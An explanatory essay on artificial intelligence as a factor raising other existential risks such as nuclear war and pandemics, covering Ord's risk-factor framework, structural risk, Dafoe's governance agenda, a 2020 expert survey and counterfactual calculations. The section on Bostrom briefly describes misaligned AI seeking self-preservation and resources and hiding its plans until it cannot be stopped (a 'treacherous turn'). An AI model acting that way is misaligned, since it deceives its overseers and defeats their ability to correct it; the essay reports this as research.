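# Artificial intelligence as a factor that raises other existential risks

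## What it means to call AI a risk factor

An existential risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and existential risk have mostly treated AI as a possible immediate cause of such a catastrophe, in which an AI system with goals its developers did not intend permanently takes control of the world. AI could also contribute less directly, by making a nuclear war more likely, pushing powerful states into conflict, damaging people's ability to judge what is true in an emergency, or weakening the institutions that have to manage one. The immediate cause would then be missiles or a virus, and AI would be one of the reasons the war began or the outbreak got out of control.

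In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesized that AI that already existed or was close to deployment could magnify known dangers. They argued that recommender systems, surveillance tools, AI in cyber operations and an arms race over AI could all do this, even if nobody ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. They mapped possible causal pathways but did not consider how far AI's benefits might offset them.

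### Catastrophes, risk factors and security factors

The vocabulary comes largely from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats this as essentially equivalent to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord described two others in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that gains permanent control of the whole world.

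Because the loss has to be permanent, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation later recovered. But permanence is hard to define. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that is almost certain to last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Greaves thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe, but it would not if "potential" meant the best future that remains possible, since the good future can still happen. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event can then be an existential catastrophe even if a small chance of rescue remains.

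EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, following Ord's book, defines a risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as something that decreases it. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war could lead states to build more dangerous weapons and stop them from cooperating against other threats, even if the war itself did not destroy humanity's potential. He has mentioned better education as a possible security factor.

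Ord, who worked on global health before he turned to existential risk, took the idea from public health. Researchers there divide the world's deaths and illness in two ways. One is by disease, such as cancer or heart disease. The other is by risk factors that contribute to many diseases. They ask, for example, how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, or how many years of healthy life the world loses to alcohol. A smoker's fatal heart attack belongs under heart disease in the first count and under smoking in the second, so adding the two counts would count that death twice.

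Existential risk can be viewed in the same two ways. Asteroids, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI correspond to the diseases, and great-power war corresponds to smoking. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord asked how much lower the total risk would be if a century without great-power war were guaranteed. He guessed that it would fall by something like a tenth. The reduction is measured in percentage points of existential risk, the same unit as for an asteroid or a pandemic, so a factor can be compared directly with a risk. The contributions of different factors need not sum to 100%, because they overlap. Removing one factor may achieve less if another has already been removed.

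The analogy between AI and smoking is imperfect. Smoking is a risk factor but not a disease, whereas AI counts as both, because a takeover by misaligned AI is itself an existential risk and AI may also worsen several others. AI can also be a security factor, for instance when it helps scientists plan a response to a danger, so it is clearer to say which use of AI is a risk factor, and compared with what alternative. Epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers and non-smokers, but there is no sample of existential catastrophes to study, so estimates of the effect of removing a factor rest on arguments about mechanisms.

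### The structural perspective

In the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided AI's dangers into misuse, where somebody uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Misuse would include a political operative releasing a faked video before an election. A self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes would be an accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, and therefore on remedies aimed at that step, such as punishing the culprit or improving the engineering.

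Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War to show how a technology that works exactly as intended can still put decision-makers in a more dangerous position. According to a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to bring the war about and to widen it. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and governments that were uncertain of each other's plans and acting largely in defence could not risk waiting. On this account, nobody misused the railways and they did not malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but their point requires only that this account be possible.

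Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a structural perspective, which means looking at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of the people who make decisions. An analyst might ask, for example, whether AI makes it harder to tell a defensive move from an offensive one, adds to uncertainty between rivals, or makes a competition look winner-take-all. In the two older approaches, an analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person without the motive or the access, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases, changing one agent prevents the harm. An analyst who takes the structural perspective suspects from the start that changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

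Existing structures also affect how AI behaves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit, and a better vision system would not have removed that pressure.

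These two directions correspond to a split that Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, later made between two groups of risks:

- AI risks with structural causes. The Uber crash belongs here, and so do stories in which companies and armies hand over control to AI systems bit by bit, because anyone who holds back falls behind.
- "Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. Here the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI at all. Their examples include states that use AI to find each other's nuclear launch sites, and cheap machine-written misinformation that makes a coordinated response to a global crisis harder.

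AI as a risk factor for other catastrophes falls mainly in the second group.

### Why the "structural share" of risk may have no answer

Clarke and Whittlestone qualified their split by warning that structure is first of all a perspective, which anyone can apply to any risk, including one that looks like simple misuse or an accident. If so, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort "structural risk" as a whole deserves.

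Suppose that researchers publish a dangerous model because their careers reward publication, and a malicious person then uses it to cause a disaster. The career incentive and the malicious person were both necessary for the disaster, so the whole harm could be attributed to either one, and any division such as "60% structural" would be arbitrary. But one can still ask how much lower the risk would be if the incentive changed. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend questions of this form, and Ord's question about great-power war has the same form.

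Not everyone has followed the warning. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper on the trade-offs of aligning AGI, repeats the complaint that the division into misuse and accidents neglects structural risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind made structural risks a separate category beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The category covers harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. Google DeepMind separated them because it was grouping risks by the kind of remedy they need, and an AI developer can do much less by itself about harms that call for new norms or institutions. A category with unclear boundaries may be good enough for that purpose, but it would be a poor basis for dividing up a total probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also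 sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but adds that the categories are not mutually exclusive.

In a later exchange with a reader, one of the post's authors went further and doubted that the abstraction was useful. The author now thought that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of these. The reader had objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, since the engineers must have realised that they were probably making the car less safe. The law has more precise terms for such conduct, including recklessness and negligence.

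### Two ways to raise the risk from a hazard

A hazard is the event that does the damage, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. For any one hazard, a short equation separates the two points at which AI could make matters worse:

**risk from a hazard = chance that it occurs × chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe**

In symbols, the right-hand side is P(H) × P(C | H), where H is the hazard, C is an existential catastrophe that results from it, and the vertical bar means "given that".

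To use invented numbers, if the chance of a nuclear war this century were 10%, and the chance that such a war became an existential catastrophe were 2%, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.2%. If AI raised the chance of war to 15%, the risk would rise to 0.3%. The risk would rise by the same amount if AI instead weakened the recovery and so raised the second chance from 2% to 3%. If AI did both, the risk would be 0.45%, more than the 0.4% reached by adding the two increases separately. Because the two chances are multiplied, the proportional change in each determines the effect on the risk. EA Forum's *Defense in depth* makes the same point about protection, that halving either term halves the total, however large or small that term was.

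The second term combines several stages. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides any extinction risk into three stages: it starts to cause damage, grows to a global scale and reaches everyone. The matching layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience. Prevention keeps the first term of the equation low, while response and resilience keep the second low. The paper describes underlying risk factors as events or conditions that may weaken these layers without threatening immediate extinction themselves.

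For the hazards that people most often connect with AI, the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe if they occurred is poorly known and may be small. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction. In his 2024 lecture *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he knew of no established scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation, though he expected the arsenals to grow. Doubling the chance of nuclear war would double the existential risk from it, all else equal, but might still add very little to total existential risk.

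The "all else equal" condition matters because a change in one term can also change the other. If AI made limited nuclear exchanges more common without changing the likelihood of all-out war, the first term, the probability of nuclear war, would rise. But the average nuclear war would be smaller, so the second term, the probability that such a war leads to existential catastrophe, would fall, and the product might hardly change. Raising one term while holding the other fixed assumes that the additional wars or pandemics would resemble those that would have happened anyway.

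### Four cases

Takeover by misaligned AI is a direct AI risk, meaning that AI systems are the immediate cause of the catastrophe. The takeover may still have earlier structural causes, and weaker AI may be among them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that an arms race over today's systems could establish habits of cutting corners on safety that last until somebody builds AGI.

AI could help cause a nuclear war by exposing hidden missiles. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and states protect that ability partly by hiding missiles and submarines. If a rival's AI could find them in sensor data, a government might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if the fighting involved no AI systems,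 though they leave open how plausible the scenario is.

Papers nevertheless classify this case differently. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) discusses it under the ways AI could worsen conflict, while *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls nuclear instability an underrepresented "catastrophic AI risk". Both describe nearly the same causes, so the label matters mainly when risks are added together. If an estimate of total risk from AI and another for nuclear war both include this war, adding them counts it twice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes a similar problem among its own pathways from conflict to catastrophe, because the spread of AI capabilities drives several of them.

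**AI help in making a pathogen.** This case is both a misuse of AI and a contribution to a hazard older than AI. In his 2024 lecture, Ord argued that language models could make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer and release a dangerous pathogen. He did not think this changed the nature of the risk, because biotechnology was already becoming available to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but as more people become able to cause one, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. AI speeds up the spread of this ability, and so raises the first term. It might also raise the second, if it helped someone design a more lethal or more contagious agent than they could have managed alone.

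One way to classify these cases is by who decides to make and release the pathogen. AI is a risk factor for a biological catastrophe as long as a person makes that choice. If a misaligned AI system released the pathogen in pursuit of its own ends, the case would belong with takeover, with the pathogen as the system's weapon. The cases in between involve systems that do more and more of the design and laboratory planning for a person who contributes little beyond the wish to do harm. This distinction also doesn't determine who should act. A developer may be able to remove dangerous abilities from a model before releasing it, so developers have much more control over this risk factor than over the exposed missiles.

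AI-made falsehoods could ruin the response to a pandemic. If the virus arose without help from AI, the first term is unchanged. AI raises the second term because the falsehoods lead people to refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine. The outbreak then spreads further, and a disaster that societies could have contained comes closer to one from which they do not recover. Spreading the falsehoods on purpose is misuse of AI, and making them easier to produce changes incentives, so the case is both misuse and structural.

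It is harder to say how much of the failure AI caused. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count social media recommender systems as AI, and by that definition AI contributed to the waves of misinformation during Covid-19. If only AI-generated text and images count, most of the damage came before the technology. Ord observed that governments and publics pulled together in the first months of the pandemic, then divided along existing national and political lines. Such divisions would weaken the response to the next pandemic with or without AI, so AI's contribution is only the further damage it does to the response.

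## How the idea widened AI strategy

The original argument for existential risk from AI concerned one very capable system with the wrong goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known version. Over the following years, researchers who studied what governments and AI developers should do about AI added other routes to catastrophe, including wars in which AI is only one of the causes. These additions changed which problems the researchers studied and which kinds of experts they wanted.

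### One system taking control

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in virtually every area. He thought a single AI project might get so far ahead of the others that its system could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. To explain how this could happen, he described the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once a system could do AI research itself, it would add to that effort, and its intelligence might then grow very quickly.

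Two further claims explained why this prospect could be dangerous. The first was that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people. The second was that systems with different final goals would tend to find the same intermediate goals useful, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. A system still too weak to resist its makers might hide its plans until nobody could stop it, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

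If this is right, almost everything depends on the goals of the first superintelligent system, and the most useful work is to learn how to set those goals safely before anyone builds it. Miles Brundage reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He praised its detailed treatment of safe design, including systems that would only answer questions, but found little concrete advice on policy. Bostrom proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this principle hard to disagree with, but thought the book gave little help in deciding which technologies were dangerous or protective, or how to change their pace.

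According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's last chapter, he favoured strategic analysis, above all the search for ideas that could overturn current priorities. He also wanted to build up a group of capable supporters and well-informed donors. Next on the list were technical safety research and better practices among AI researchers. Nearly all of these recommendations concerned the people who would build superintelligence or pay for work on its safety.

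Some early critics doubted that a single project would dominate. Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that "intelligence" just means being good at many mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it. Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. If he was right, many companies and governments would have powerful AI at about the same time, and much would depend on how they treated each other. Bostrom's book had a chapter on such cases, but most readers remembered other parts. Brundage added that AI already affected billions of people every day, so governing it better might be important even if superintelligence never arrived.

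### War joins the list

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, set out a research programme for the political side of the subject. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, listed four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- Totalitarian rule could become very hard to overthrow, because surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons would shift power from the public to its leaders.
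- Great powers could go to war, possibly with nuclear weapons. One of them might attack because AI gave an advantage to whoever struck first, or because it feared a rival's growing strength. A crisis could also escalate faster than people could manage.
- Developers could build broadly superhuman systems that were not fully aligned with human values.
- Competition could erode what people value, as each competitor repeatedly gave up some of its aims in order to keep up with the others.

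Takeover by misaligned AI was now one of four risks, and Dafoe thought it much more likely if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety measures take time and resources. He described all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible for them. These harms would be especially hard to manage because they would cross borders and generations. He concluded that the right institutions might be nearly necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. Dafoe's readers would have to learn about treaties, regulators and armies as well as machine design, which had been Bostrom's main subject.

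Dafoe's research questions were correspondingly broad. He asked whether AI would make nuclear retaliation less secure, whether it would favour attackers over defenders, and under what conditions a state would take control of AI research. He also asked what sort of event might start an international race, and how countries could avoid or end one.

The programme still began with very advanced AI. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory that expects to reach superhuman ability in areas such as cyber operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. His subject was "transformative AI", which could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He included changes smaller than the industrial revolution, though he acknowledged that a broad definition could dilute effort.

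Elsewhere, Dafoe included risks from less advanced AI. In slides for a talk at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, he listed nuclear stability among the extreme challenges from near-term AI. The summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, mentions image analysis that could reveal most of the submarines countries rely on to respond to a nuclear attack. A system could do this without having goals of its own or being good at anything else.

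### Three views of AI

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe explained why some researchers noticed these dangers and others did not. He distinguished three views of what AI might become.

On the superintelligence view, the main concern is an agent whose abilities vastly exceed those of people. On the ecology view, AI is a diverse population of systems, some resembling agents and others more like services or corporations. In Hanson's version, machine agents have displaced humans economically without any single moment of takeover. The researcher Eric Drexler instead expected many superhuman but narrow services, which he thought would be easier to make safe. On a third view, the most common among economists, AI is a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Such a technology can change the economy, the balance of military power and the cost of surveillance even if each application is ordinary.

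In the superintelligence view, the causes of harm are easy to trace because the AI system does the damage itself, and the obvious moment to prevent it is just before someone deploys the system. The structural perspective also applies to general-purpose technologies, which cause harm through a longer chain of many people's decisions. Dafoe used the combustion engine as an example. It contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving armoured warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to trace any of these to one person's malice or carelessness.

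He adopted Ord's term "existential risk factor" for dangers of this kind and, like Ord, used the example of smoking to argue that a factor could deserve as much attention as a more immediate cause. His examples included fairly mundane advances in sensors and cyberweapons, which could make nuclear war more likely, and shifts in national power, which could break the bargains that keep countries at peace. In another example, AI is a risk factor for a direct AI risk. He suggested that social media had arguably weakened democracies' ability to deliberate, and that this would make their governments worse at managing advanced AI.

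Dafoe wrote that an intense race makes everyone more willing to cut corners on safety. One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since many people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. The reader thought the real problem was that an unsafe AI system endangers people who neither built nor bought it. Dafoe agreed that this made a race much worse, but argued that a competitor can also rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up.

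According to Dafoe, competitive pressure depends on how much a little more investment would raise a competitor's chance of winning. It would make no difference in a pure lottery, or to a competitor who is hopelessly behind or comfortably ahead. When rivals are close, it may make a large difference, so they spend more on winning and less on everything else. Where safety helps a competitor win, competition will encourage it. Dafoe's claim therefore applies only to close contests and to the kinds of safety that do not help anyone win them.

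### Who to hire and whose decisions count

Dafoe argued that the more weight someone gives to the superintelligence view, especially if superintelligence might arrive soon and suddenly, the more sense it makes to concentrate on giving the few groups likely to build it the best possible safety expertise, organisation and culture. On the other two views, the risk may be just as high, but it is spread over many more scenarios, and existing institutions do more to determine the outcome. Opportunities to reduce the risk are also more spread out.

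The important decisions might then belong to generals, diplomats or heads of state as well as to AI researchers and chief executives. A researcher studying how AI affects nuclear war has to understand deterrence, nuclear command and control, satellite imagery and undersea sensors. Others would need to know about competition law or trade. Dafoe therefore recommended a varied portfolio of research, closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking.

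He also estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than published answers, such as training people, building networks and giving trustworthy experts some standing with decision-makers. For technical safety research, he put this share lower, but still above half.

Dafoe's main illustration was the failed attempt to place nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs as early as 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the negotiations depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, and nobody could have planned for these decades ahead. Dafoe inferred that having many kinds of experts ready was more useful than having a finished plan.

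The example supports his case for flexibility, but he offered no data for the 80%. If most of the value does lie in people and connections, a funder will also find it hard to tell whether a broad programme is working. Another reader of the essay doubted that this was one field, because a government project to build superintelligence seemed to have little in common with policies to protect equality from ordinary AI. One reply was that the field was young and people would specialise once they knew which problems were most pressing.

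### What researchers believed in 2020

A survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, published in 2021, gives some idea of how much specialists' views already differed. In August 2020 they sent it to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had caused it.

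Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the "superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many systems accidentally learn during training to seek influence, and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, which is more gradual, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war between humans that AI had made worse and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. A final option covered anything else.

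Each of the five scenarios had a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. War was thus rated about as likely as the classic takeover by one system. Among the respondents, 69% said they now gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than when they entered the field. Misaligned AI was still the largest concern, however, with a median combined probability of 50% for its three scenarios.

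The medians were similar, but individual researchers' estimates varied widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

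The survey's definitions make its results harder to interpret. It counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covered catastrophes that AI caused directly and those for which it was a significant risk factor, but also those that happened because AI was not advanced enough to prevent them. One reader asked about a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if one had been built by then. The researchers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, and accepted that respondents might not have understood this.

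The test for war was stricter than the usual meaning of a risk factor. Respondents were to count a war only if there would have been no catastrophe without developments in AI. If AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from, hypothetically, 1% to 1.5%, it would clearly be a risk factor, but when a war broke out, it might be impossible to tell whether it would have happened anyway. Respondents had to judge such cases themselves and may have done so differently.

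The paper also acknowledged that the scenarios were hard to keep separate. A war might begin because a state feared a rival's AI, and end with misaligned military systems in control. No named scenario covered a pandemic made worse by AI-generated falsehoods that ruined the response. A respondent worried about that would have had to choose "other", so the share for war does not represent all the indirect risks.

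Respondents divided a single total among the scenarios, so someone who had learned of new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe might lower the share for superintelligence while thinking a takeover just as likely as before. The 69% therefore also doesn't show that most respondents had come to think a superintelligence takeover less plausible in itself. According to the survey, almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

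The published figures were all conditional on a catastrophe, and the full results did not appear with them. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that draws on the full version, gives a median estimate of about 10% for the total risk from AI, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and those in technical work were somewhat more worried about misaligned systems, a difference the post gives as roughly 10% against 15%. Each group may have known its own subject better, or people may choose a field because they already fear the dangers it deals with. In either case, the mix of people invited would have affected how likely war appeared.

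### From existing AI to known hazards

The war scenario in the survey left open how advanced the AI had to be. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who limited themselves to existing and near-term AI, hoped to connect two groups of researchers who seldom discussed each other's work, those who studied the present social harms of AI and those who studied existential risk. They drew a graph that runs from such systems, through their effects on society, to hazards that others had already identified. Its main pathways are these:

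| What AI affects | How the danger grows | Where the pathway leads |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An AI arms race | Misaligned AGI; resources diverted from other dangers |
| Relations between states | War between great powers | Nuclear and biological risks |
| Social media | Changes in how people behave collectively | Biological and environmental risks; poor political decisions |
| Relations between states and companies | Lobbying and disputes over regulation | Poor political decisions |
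| Relations between states and citizens | Surveillance | A lasting repressive regime |
| Design of pathogens | Deliberate misuse | Biological risk |
| Energy use | Carbon emissions from training models | Environmental risk |

Poor political decisions and diverted resources are general factors in the graph because they weaken the response to almost any hazard. An asteroid, for example, becomes more dangerous if an arms race distracts governments from preparing for it. Cybersecurity has no direct link to a hazard in the graph. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought it mattered mainly through its effect on relations between states, for instance if attack becomes easier than defence.

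They used the graph to roughly rank AI's effects. Its effects on relations between states are linked to five of the six hazards they considered, while its effects on relations between states and citizens are linked to only one, a stable repressive regime. They therefore suggested that future research pay particular attention to AI's effects on relations between states. They called such conclusions highly uncertain because the ranking depends on how strong each link is and how much each hazard contributes to the total risk.

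Counting links is a poor substitute for measuring them. The graph includes the carbon emissions from training AI models, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate of 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a single language model. That is about as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing, but a negligible share of the world's emissions. These emissions still get an arrow, just as the path from international rivalry to nuclear war does. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the hazards. If another author split repressive regimes into several types, surveillance would appear more important even though nothing in the world had changed.

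The graph is also limited because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen left AI's benefits out of the assessment. In cyber operations, for example, AI can help attackers design precise and complex attacks, but it can also help defenders notice intrusions and respond to them. They mention both effects, and find persuasive, though disputed, reasons to think that attackers have the advantage. Finding the net effect would require estimating both sides and comparing the result with a world in which states used less AI. Without that work, the graph can show which mechanisms need study, but even a strong link in it does not establish that AI raises the total risk from a given hazard.

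### How the wider view lasted

Dafoe still defended a broad approach two years after his essay. His handbook chapter *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), which has the same main title as his earlier agenda, again put great-power war beside the problem of controlling advanced AI. The heading that had once covered only totalitarianism now included inequality, social upheaval, polarisation and vulnerability to manipulation. He considered security competition between great powers a particular challenge because it can create existential risks and is among the hardest things to govern.

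Dafoe's three views of AI had also changed. Superintelligence and the ecology of systems were no longer separate views, and he now looked at AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. General-purpose technologies tend to make economies grow, but they also shift wealth and power, and the people and countries that expect to lose may resist or even fight. Many are important to military strength, and their civilian and military uses are often hard to separate, which makes arms control harder. The information technology view draws attention to surveillance, propaganda and how people coordinate. Dafoe presented these claims as hypotheses for others to test.

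He also argued that the field should not have to choose between present harms and extreme risks. Where possible, he wanted researchers to work on "scalable governance", meaning solutions to current problems that would still be useful when AI was far more powerful. This gives a broad programme a way to set priorities, though a government might reasonably disagree about which present arrangements would remain useful.

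More recent classifications, such as those in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, still include indirect risks. These risks are harder for developers to address in their own safety work. A company can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but it has no comparable test for whether the release will reduce trust between two nuclear powers.

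## How a factor's contribution is calculated

Ord asks how much lower total existential risk would be without great-power war, which means subtracting the risk that would remain from the total. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the total for the coming century at one in six, so his guess that it would be a tenth lower comes to between one and two percentage points.

### Three measures of a factor

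Let X stand for an existential catastrophe from any cause this century, and let f be the level of the factor, for instance the chance of a great-power war. Ord's subtraction then becomes:

**P(X | f at its present level) − P(X | f at its minimum)**

This is the factor's contribution to existential risk, or how much safer the world would be without it.

A factor that contributes little now could still get much worse. To measure that, one compares the present with the worst level the factor could reach:

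**P(X | f at its maximum) − P(X | f at its present level)**

This figure matters more to a government that wants to know how much it stands to lose if a peaceful relationship breaks down.

Most foundations and ministries can only hope to change a factor slightly, so they need to know how much P(X) changes relative to a small change in f from its present level. This slope is the derivative of P(X) with respect to f.

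Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 30%, and that total existential risk would be 20% with such a war and 15% without one. The total risk is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 15% = 16.5%. Ruling out the war would lower the total by 1.5 percentage points, and making it certain would raise the total by 3.5. Each percentage point cut from the chance of war would lower the total by 0.05 points. All three results follow from the five-point gap between the risk with the war and the risk without it, because the total rises linearly with the chance of war.

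In reality the line would probably curve. Ord's guess of a tenth included the benefits of better cooperation and of building fewer weapons, and states would start to get these benefits as soon as they feared war less. The 20% and the 15% would then fall along with the chance of war.

### What to compare AI with

The obvious minimum for both great-power war and smoking is zero. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, uses a general formula that compares people's present exposure to a risk factor with an alternative, which for tobacco is often no exposure. For AI, at least three alternatives are reasonable.

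The broadest comparison is with a world without AI. Subtracting the risk in that world from the risk in ours gives AI's total effect, good and bad. But nobody can create such a world, and it is hard to describe. For example, if recommender systems count as AI, as they do for Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, social media would also have developed very differently.

Someone deciding whether to support a halt in AI development would do better to compare the risk if AI keeps advancing with the risk if it stays at today's level. The harm that today's systems would do in both cases cancels out, leaving only the effect of further progress. Even if AI stayed at today's level, armies and companies would go on adopting existing systems for years.

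For a regulator, the most useful comparison may be between the actual risk and the risk in a world where AI is just as capable but people deploy it with care. In that world, developers might remove dangerous biological abilities from their models, and armed forces might keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The difference between the two risks is the part that better rules could avoid. Its size depends on how much care the researcher thinks possible, so two researchers who agree about every danger could give different figures.

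The choice of alternative can change the size of AI's contribution and even reverse its sign. Suppose that existing AI has made the world slightly safer on balance. If the next generation of systems makes the world more dangerous than it would have been without any AI, comparing the present course with a freeze gives a larger contribution than comparing it with no AI. If the next generation undoes only part of the earlier benefit, AI is a risk factor compared with a freeze and a security factor compared with no AI.

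The level of AI also can't be measured on a single scale. Better AI for tracking an enemy's missiles might raise the risk of war, while better AI for detecting new diseases lowers the risk from pandemics. The world with the least AI is therefore not necessarily the safest, and the slope of risk against AI depends on which use of AI grows.

In epidemiology, *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the average causal effect of an exposure as the risk of disease in a population minus the risk if the exposure took some baseline value. In the formula, the word "do" marks the second risk to show that the researcher imagines changing the exposure, rather than just looking at people who already have the baseline value. People who don't smoke may also drink less and exercise more, so a researcher who simply compared them with smokers would attribute to tobacco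 some of the harm done by other habits.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If the great powers had managed to halt AI development, they would probably trust each other unusually well, and that trust alone would make war less likely. A researcher who asked how dangerous such a world would be might attribute the effects of the trust to the halt. Ord avoids this mistake for great-power war by imagining that somebody presses a button and the possibility of war disappears.

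A factor's estimated contribution also depends on what else is allowed to change when the factor is removed. The Canadian study holds everything except smoking equal. Ord, by contrast, imagined a century without climate change and supposed that the people who now fight it would turn to other problems, and that tension between countries would ease. Removing AI would similarly free a great deal of money and talent, some of which might go into other dangerous technologies. Researchers can choose whether to count such effects, but two estimates are comparable only if they treat them the same way.

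Total existential risk includes takeover by misaligned AI, so a world without AI lacks that risk too. Ord's subtraction, applied to AI as a whole, therefore combines the direct risk from AI with AI's contribution to other catastrophes. To isolate the contribution, a researcher has to exclude takeover from total risk both with and without AI. Ord separated direct risk from contribution for climate change, which he also considered both a risk and a risk factor. He roughly guessed that its direct risk was 0.1% and that its effect as a factor was between 0.1% and 1%.

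### An invented example

The existential risk from a single hazard is the chance that it occurs multiplied by the chance that it then becomes an existential catastrophe. In an example with invented numbers, the first chance is 10% and the second is 2% without AI, and AI multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 1.2.

| | Chance that the hazard occurs | Chance that it becomes existential | Existential risk |
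|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
| AI affects only the first chance | 15% | 2% | 0.30% |
| AI affects only the second chance | 10% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| AI affects both | 15% | 2.4% | 0.36% |

AI adds 0.16 percentage points in all. The first change alone would add 0.10 points and the second alone would add 0.04. The remaining 0.02 points come from their interaction, because the extra hazards that AI causes are also more likely to end in an existential catastrophe.

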